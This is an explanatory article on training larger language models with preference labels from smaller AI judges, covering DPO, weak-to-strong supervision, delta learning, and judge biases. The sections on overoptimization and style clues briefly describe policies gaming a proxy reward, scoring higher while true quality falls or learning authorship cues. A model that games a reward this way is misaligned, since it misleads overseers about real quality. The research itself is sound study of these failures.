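# Training larger language models on preference labels from smaller AI judges

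## How comparisons from one model train another

A large language model first learns to continue text and needs further training to answer questions. Lambert (2026) illustrates the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that further training. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only learned to continue text, completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with state governors, executive orders and stray search metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

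Much of this later training uses comparisons. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one picked. Until late 2022, the judge was nearly always a person. Since then, developers have often used another language model as the judge, typically one larger than the model being trained. The judge can also be smaller, by a factor of a hundred in some experiments, but how well that works is much less settled.

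### From prompt to label

The model being trained is called the *policy*. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two candidate responses. The *judge* picks the better response, and its verdict is the *preference label*. A hard label records only which response won, while a soft label gives the probability that the first response wins, such as 0.6. Training this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are human, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is a language model.

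Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of language models used as judges, write the judge as a function $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$ from candidate responses to a result. With $n = 1$ the judge scores one response in isolation, and with $n = 2$ it compares two. Either will do for making a label, because two separate scores also put the responses in order. (There are several ways of getting a verdict out of a model, and small models are fussier about them.)

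Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses. They keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the *reference model*. Then they sample two responses, often from the SFT model, for each of many thousands of prompts, and the judge labels one response in each pair as better.

### The reward model and the leash

Turning labels into training requires some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

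$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

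In RLHF proper, developers then train a *reward model* to estimate the scores. This is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each response. Write $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

which shrinks as the reward model scores the winner further above the loser. With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

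$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so the policy should keep producing such text. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

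### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues' own contribution was a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), and most of the small-judge experiments use it or something close to it. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

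$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

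The quantity $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*. A model trained with DPO can therefore also score responses, which makes DPO a convenient way to build a small judge.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has brought the log-ratios for one pair to +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The next update raises the probability of the chosen response a little more and lowers that of the rejected one.

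If the judge mislabels this pair, the margin becomes −0.3, the loss is about 0.854, and the update moves the policy toward the worse response. This update is also stronger than the one under the right label, because the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner), which is 0.426 under the right label and 0.574 under the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues included this weight to concentrate training on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, and in their experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate. But when a label is wrong, the weight treats a pair that the policy already orders correctly as an error. Noise-robust versions of the loss were developed to address this problem.

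Neither loss includes a term for who supplied the label or how large the judge was. When DPO is run on fixed pairs, the judge affects training only by ranking the two responses in each pair.

### Where AI judges came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for RLHF before it was applied to chatbots. People compared short clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and the agent learned from those comparisons without access to the true reward. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some novel behaviours.

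Language models needed far more labels, typically tens of thousands from humans. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of those human labels with labels from a model and introduced the term RLAIF. The researchers first had a model critique and revise its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next they sampled pairs of responses to harmful prompts and asked a language model, in multiple-choice form, which response better fit a principle from a "constitution" of roughly ten. These labels covered only harmlessness, so the researchers kept human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. Crowdworkers preferred the final policy to earlier ones that had learned from human labels of harm.

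In that paper, Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision of AI might keep working if the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to that of the system it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned with its developers' goals. The first condition is a challenge to the case for small judges. Their measurements also favored large judges. On 438 comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models picked the better response more often, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human feedback. Most later work also used large judges. In the main experiments of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the judge was PaLM 2 Large and the policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a smaller model from the same Google family.

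### What makes a judge small

"Smaller" can refer to a judge's parameter count, its capability, or the price of each verdict. These usually go together, but a comparison in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) shows how a judge can be smaller in one sense and not another.

Tao and Li used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of dialogues in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They filtered it to 100,000 training pairs and split it in two. They used the human labels in one part to train a judge, with SFT on the winning responses and then DPO. For the other part, they discarded the human labels and had the judge relabel each pair, with the response that had the higher implicit reward as the winner. They then trained a policy on the relabelled pairs, again with SFT and DPO.

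Four judges provided preference labels for training a policy, OPT-1.3B (OPT is an older family of open models). Three of them, OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, went through the judge training just described. They produced policies of nearly the same quality, although the largest judge has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The fourth, GPT-4, got a written prompt and no training, and OPT-125M could outperform it as a judge.

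So a very small model can be a better judge than a much larger one on a given task. OPT-125M had learned from thousands of verdicts by the same pool of crowdworkers whose preferences defined the task, while GPT-4 had only a description to work from. We can infer little from this result about how OPT-125M would do on prompts unlike those in HH-RLHF, where general capability ought to matter more.

### Cheap labels

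The obvious reason to use a small judge is to save money, but nearly all of the saving comes from replacing human labellers. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a frontier model at under a cent. For 100,000 pairs, human labels would cost at least \$100,000 and frontier-model labels less than \$1,000. Switching from a frontier judge to a small one can therefore save at most another \$1,000.

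Tuning a small judge requires human labels. The smallest split that Tao and Li tried kept 1/16 of the human labels, or 6,250 pairs. At Lambert's prices, buying those labels would cost more than having a frontier model label the whole dataset. Lambert thinks training one's own judge is generally unnecessary because the leading models already get extensive training for the job, but he makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information.

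The cost comparison changes if suitable human labels already exist or if the judge has to run continuously. Lee and colleagues also tested a variant of RLAIF with no reward model, in which the judge scores each response as the policy produces it during reinforcement learning. For this variant, they switched to PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge to reduce computing costs.

### A rehearsal for harder supervision

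The other reason is that human supervisors will be in the position of the small judge if AI systems come to do things that people cannot reliably evaluate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed studying this problem in advance by having weak models supervise strong ones.

Their procedure has three steps. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels and record its accuracy on the task (*weak*). Use its predictions as labels to fine-tune a large model, and record that model's accuracy (*weak-to-strong*). Then fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to see what it could have done (*ceiling*). The summary statistic is the performance gap recovered:

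$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the large model ended up no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels did not hurt its performance. The PGR could be well above 0 because a large pretrained model may already know how to do the task, so the labels only need to draw out that knowledge. But the large model could also learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and plain fine-tuning would lead to this with unlimited training data.

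On standard language-processing benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and GPT-4's ceiling. On the task closest to preference training, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, the recovery was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. As a hypothetical example, if the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, a 10% recovery brings the large model to 61%.

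Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so the figure does not show how much a policy's performance would suffer. They also thought their set-up was too easy in some respects. Pretraining text contains plenty of human-level work that a model can draw on, but it may contain no superhuman work. Future models will also probably know human errors well enough to imitate them, while present models may have no ready representation of small models' errors.

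### Three ways of keeping score

*Label agreement* is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches the human one. Lee and colleagues, who call it AI labeler alignment, first round soft labels to hard ones, so a verdict of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. The measure is inexpensive, and one can compute it before training anything, but it treats the human label as correct. Tao and Li examined the pairs on which their small judge and the crowdworkers disagreed, and found that the judge's choice was of higher quality in nearly half. Agreement also counts all errors equally, though their effects may differ. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

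*Win rate* measures the finished policy by the share of prompts on which its response beats another policy's. The figure means little unless the reader knows who judged the responses. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators, who preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time. Tao and Li used GPT-4 as the judge.

*Gold reward* goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they appointed a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for humanity. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) learned from those labels, and policies trained against the smaller ones. As training went on, the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score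 rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO) and $d$ measures the distance from the starting policy. Dropping the reward model does not get rid of the hump. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO-type training, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still takes the rise and fall as its starting point. One practical consequence is that a comparison between two judges can depend on when the experimenter stopped training.

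Evaluation methods can also disagree about the same policies. When Tao and Li trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on labels from OPT-125M, all three earned higher gold rewards than counterparts trained on human labels. But when GPT-4 compared responses for five policies, including two of these, the win rates were near 50%. The GPT-4 test used only 100 prompts, for a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest advantage. The gold reward model may also give higher scores to some of the same response traits as OPT-125M does. Tao and Li's near-parity with human labels is similarly hard to compare with the 10% recovery that Burns and colleagues report, because the first is based on a trained policy's gold reward and the second on a model's accuracy at predicting human choices.

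## Choosing the response pairs to be judged

A policy learns from the responses in a pair as well as from the label. The label only determines which response DPO makes more likely, so even a perfect judge can't help much if both responses are poor.

A toy problem in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) shows how the choice of pairs can limit what a student learns, even when every label is correct. There are 100 possible actions, ranked by their true reward. A teacher's actions cluster around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. The researchers drew 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labelled every pair correctly, and trained the student on the labels. The student improved, but it did worse than a policy that had imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions, because the student's pairs contained almost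 no high-reward actions to reinforce.

The choice of pairs also affects how much the judge matters. Almost any judge can label a pair correctly when one response is plainly better, and Tao and Li found that small judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. If the developer already knows which response is likely to be better, training may not need a judge.

The developer has to decide where the responses come from, how far apart they should be in quality, and whether to replace them as the policy changes. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, sorts common datasets by the source of their responses. Both responses may come from the policy, both may come from one other model, or each may come from a different source. Pairs that don't involve the policy can be reused to train other models. When the two responses come from different sources, the developer can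 rank the sources once and always prefer the response from the stronger one, instead of judging each pair.

### Imitating the critic

Sharma and colleagues used a mixed design, pairing one response from the policy with one from a stronger model. They wanted to know whether AI feedback added anything beyond plain imitation. In their experiments, a strong language model could be the *teacher* that wrote responses for SFT, the *critic* that labelled pairs, or the *evaluator* that compared the finished policies.

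The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They first trained the policy with SFT on the teacher's responses to 10% of the prompts, because more SFT data had added little in a preliminary test. For each of the other prompts, they paired one teacher response with one from the SFT model, had the critic choose between them, and ran DPO on the critic's choices. These mixed pairs produced better policies than the usual two samples from the SFT model, and the researchers wanted to test AI feedback under the most favorable conditions. For the same reason, they used one model as both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt. They scored policies by their win rate against an older GPT-3 model on 805 instructions.

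AI feedback improved every base model over SFT alone when GPT-3.5 was the teacher and GPT-4 was the critic. The gain was more than 10 percentage points in some cases, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts, with no feedback stage, matched or beat this pipeline for every base model. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing, so most of the apparent benefit of feedback came from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

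This result concerns the open models and datasets of early 2024, when much of the public SFT data came from GPT-3.5. Later open recipes use stronger teacher models from the start.

The remedy also assumes that the critic writes better responses than the policy. A small judge usually doesn't, and imitating it would make the policy's responses worse, closer to the judge's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, to remove all responses from models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the preferred responses that remained lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

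### Ordering pairs by who wrote them

Geng and colleagues' explanation is that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even when both are worse than what it can already write. They tested this on the recipe behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model. In the original recipe, a pool of strong models answers 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, which costs about \$10,000 for the scoring alone. They kept the prompts and the starting policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and replaced everything else. One small model wrote every chosen response and a still smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, with no judge reading any of them.

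| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, scored by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The best weak pairs did about as well as the original data. With a 3B model writing the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% as much computation. The recipe also matched the original preference data for a second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8).

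A smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, so the size rule, which always prefers the larger model's answer, produces some wrong labels. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 with the size rule. Because the size rule needs no judge, a small judge is worth running on pairs like these only if it improves on the rule's results.

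Which response is labeled as preferred does matter. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own responses over those of a related 3B model, and fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the labels. The gain is small, but no chosen response in this test was better than what the model could already produce.

### Why the difference can teach more than either response

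Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction $\theta$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and it labels an input $x$ as 1 or 0 depending on which side of a boundary $x$ falls. The correct labels come from an ideal direction $\theta^*$. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher whose labels the student should prefer, and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker teacher.

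For one input, the training step moves the student by an amount proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the two teachers' labels. If the teachers agree, the step is zero, even if both are wrong. Their shared errors therefore drop out. Averaged over many inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of this that points along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are. The rest consists of errors that the teachers don't share. The student initially improves if

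$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

where $e_0$ is the student's own error and $e_\Delta$ is the difference between the teachers' errors. The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors point the same way as the student's. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually small.

For example, a student that is right 80% of the time has a cosine of about 0.81 with the ideal direction, while teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time have cosines of about 0.59 and 0.31. Imitating the better teacher pulls the student toward a worse direction than its own. The difference between the teachers has a component of 0.28 along the ideal direction, so it can still push the student the right way. According to Geng and colleagues, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once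 $d$ exceeds 2,000.

The proof depends on the teachers' errors being more or less random, which is doubtful for language models. It also doesn't establish where the policy should stop, and one of the paper's experiments shows how far it can overshoot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two, it had learned that more headings are better and wrote an average of 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading.

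### From weak pairs to Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used delta learning for the reasoning models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. On a development version of the 7B policy, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In a later single run, reinforcement learning brought the model trained only with SFT to 71.9 and the model trained with both SFT and DPO to 74.1.

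Only one response in each pair came from a weak model. The other came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the policy. The result supports the idea that learning from the contrast between responses can help where imitating them hurts, but it doesn't test whether two weak models can improve a stronger one.

The developers also had a practical reason to do without a judge. The usual pipeline with a judge needs a varied pool of models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time. They had a larger pool for Olmo 3 Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering. For that model, they combined delta pairs with judged pairs and found the two complementary.

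### When style gives away the winner

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can lower its loss by learning to tell the two models apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easy that is. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. Someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy

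$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a guess at which model wrote a response, based only on whether it has bullet points, is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs contain the same clue.

Curci and colleagues found such clues. Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of response pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. Responses from one pair of Olmo 2 models barely differed in length, but on grade-school maths problems a simple classifier could still separate them from formatting alone, scoring 83%, where 50% is chance. For another pair of models, the score was 100%.

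They then trained policies on the prompts of an existing preference dataset, whose original responses came from many models and were ranked by an LLM judge. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while datasets built from a single pair of models changed it by −0.1 points on average. Six other policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better on the original data than on response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. During training, the policies learned to rank the single-pair data correctly far more often than the original data, but their benchmark scores didn't rise to match, as one would expect if they were learning to recognise which model wrote each response.

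This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, and the two papers differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the discrepancy. Curci and colleagues' single-pair tests did not include the Qwen 2.5 models that had worked best. In some of their pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, both models are much stronger than the policies they were meant to teach, a situation in which Geng and colleagues had also seen harm. But Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B did poorly too, so the models' greater strength can't be the whole explanation.

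Comparing with the original dataset also changes two things at once, because that dataset used a judge and more generators. To separate them, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores, still without a judge. Average gains rose for three of the four policies tested, from 0.8 to 2.0 points in the best case, but stayed well below those from the judged data. So variety accounts for part of the gap, and judging may account for some of the rest. The experiment can't show whether a small judge would have been good enough.

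### Sampling from the policy

Drawing both responses from the policy removes the clue about authorship. Both responses are then equally likely to contain bullet points or run long, so any link between such features and the labels must come from the judge's choices. The labels also cover the kind of text the policy writes, where corrections are most useful.

For a small judge, though, these are the hardest pairs. Neither response has a head start and many pairs will be close. There is also no known ranking of the sources to check the judge against. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show what such a ranking is good for. Their concern is chatbot users who click on a preferred response without reading, and they model the chance that a user picks model A's response over model B's as

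$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Here $\mu$ is how often A's response is really better, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If A's response is better 70% of the time, a fully attentive user picks it 70% of the time and a fully inattentive one picks it 50% of the time, so a long enough record of their choices can be used to tell them apart. If both responses come from the same model, $\mu$ is one half and all users pick each side half the time, however attentive they are.

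The same check would catch an AI judge that guesses at random, but not one that prefers longer responses. On Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 pairs, a judge that always picked the longer response would choose the larger model's about 82% of the time, so it would appear to be judging carefully.

The other argument for policy samples is that fixed pairs become outdated. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a policy in training drifts away from the text in its dataset, so the loss compares responses that the policy would no longer write. Online DPO avoids this by making new pairs throughout training. At each step the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO runs on the best and worst as a pair. The judge then has to run throughout training, which favours a small one because it needs less compute. A compromise that takes less compute,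 which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes, is to generate one batch from the policy before training begins or resumes and mix it with existing pairs from other models. Small judges are already used to label new policy responses. In the experiments of *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), PairRM, a small ranking model, labelled two per prompt in each round.

DPO does not require the policy's own responses, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, and sometimes the source of the responses makes little difference. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two policies. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% on pairs built from its own samples and 68.5% on pairs built from Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% on its own and 47.6% on Mistral's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so either difference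 could be noise, and both are much smaller than the gap between the two base models.

Mixed pairs have given contradictory results. Sharma and colleagues got better policies by pairing a teacher's response with the policy's, but in *InCo-DPO* (2025), a similar design did worse than using policy samples alone. The difference may be due to which responses could be preferred. Sharma and colleagues' critic could prefer either response, whereas the InCo-DPO researchers discarded every pair in which the policy's response had scored higher, so that the outside model's response was always the chosen one. They suspect that this distorted the preferences. It would also have recreated the problem with single-pair data, since the label could be predicted from which model wrote the response. When mixing sources, it seems safer to keep the pairs in which the policy's response is preferred.

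### How wide a gap

Geng and colleagues also varied the quality gap directly. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate each model's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Policies did better as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. Two of the datasets made the policy worse than it was before preference training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the policy became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected responses. The researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

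A developer who samples from the policy can widen the quality gap within each pair by drawing more responses and keeping only the ones the judge scores highest and lowest, as online DPO does. Suppose the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a small judge scores each response with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If the judge compares two random responses, its label is right 75% of the time and the chosen response is better by 0.8 on average. If it scores eight responses with the same error and the developer keeps the top and bottom ones, the label is right about 96% of the time and the average advantage is 2.0, because responses that are further apart in quality are much easier to rank.

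That works because the errors are random. If the judge is instead biased toward long responses, picking the highest- and lowest-scored responses widens the difference in length just as much as the difference in quality, and the policy learns from both.

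## Getting usable labels from a small model

A developer can get preference labels from a small model in three main ways: prompt it to choose between two responses, fine-tune it on human labels to output a score, or train it with DPO and compare implicit rewards. The method matters a lot when the model is small, because a model that is close to useless when prompted can be a decent judge after fine-tuning.

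### Prompting for a 1 or a 2

A prompted judge needs no training, and no human labels except some to check its accuracy. Lee and colleagues used this procedure for RLAIF:

1. Write a prompt with instructions, the text to respond to, two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=".
2. Run the model and read the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token.
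3. Rescale the two probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Swap the responses, run the model again, and average the two results for each response.

Suppose response A comes first, and the model assigns 0.48 to "1" and 0.12 to "2", with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling gives A a probability of 0.80. When A comes second, its rescaled probability is 0.40. The soft label for A is the average, 0.60.

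In this example, the judge picked whichever response came first in both orders, so a label from a single run would have depended entirely on the order. But the judge favoured the first response more strongly when it was A (0.80) than when it was B (0.60), and averaging the two orders preserves that difference.

Each pair takes two passes through the model, which use little compute because the model predicts only one token per pass. Labeling takes more compute if the judge writes out its reasoning before answering. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens for this reasoning.

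### Position bias

Small judges most need a second pass with the order of the summaries swapped. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position in both orders 18% of the time, PaLM 2 Small 21%, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small 56%. When this happened, Large picked the first position in 94% of cases, whereas Small and Extra-Small picked the second in 91% and 99%. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that judges favour the first summary.

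Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes position bias from the choice of winner if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. Let the log-odds of choosing A be $c + b$ when A comes first and $c - b$ when it comes second, where $c$ reflects the content and $b$ the position. The average probability of A is then above 0.5 exactly when $c$ is positive, however large $b$ is.

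Averaging the two passes' probabilities still distorts the soft label. With $c = 0.35$, an unbiased judge would give A a probability of 0.59. If $b = 4.2$, the two passes give 0.99 and 0.02, which average to just over 0.50, so the mild preference almost disappears. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 0.59, which could be worth doing if the developer plans to weight labels by the judge's confidence.

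Fixing position bias can also expose another bias. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran 50 open judges of widely varying sizes on eight tests. Averaging over both answer orders raised mean agreement with the reference labels from 57.7% to 62.5% and helped on seven of the eight tests. The exception was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Agreement there fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation is that position bias had been partly masking the judges' bias toward longer answers.

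### How agreement depends on size

PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with the human label on 62.7% of summary pairs, Small on 73.8%, and Large on 78.0%, with each judge's preferences averaged over both orders of the summaries. Human annotators agree with each other on about 73–77% of pairs in that dataset, so the large judge appears as good as a human annotator. The comparison somewhat favors the large judge, because Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident.

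Position bias could explain most of the accuracy gap between the two smaller judges. If averaging yields a coin flip whenever a judge sticks to one position, Extra-Small must be right on 79% of its remaining pairs to reach 62.7% overall, and Small must be right on 80% of its remaining pairs to reach 73.8%. This is only suggestive, since the pairs on which Extra-Small is consistent are probably easier.

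Changing the prompt had less effect than changing the model. Lee and colleagues tried detailed instructions, worked examples and written reasoning, all with the large judge:

- On summaries, detailed instructions plus reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%.
- On helpfulness, reasoning raised it from 67.8% to 69.1%, but examples lowered it.
- On harmlessness, two examples raised it from 69.4% to 72.1%.

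Giving the judge eight examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, each figure has a standard error of nearly 1 point, so some of the smaller effects may be noise. A small judge could respond differently to these methods.

Some small models newer than PaLM 2, which dates from 2023, do even worse as prompted judges, although small models have improved a lot since then. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models a rubric and had them label pairs from three datasets. The table shows the percentage of each model's choices that matched the original labels.

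| Prompted judge | Nectar | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.8 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.7 | 54.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.0 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 89.9 | 71.2 | 47.2 |

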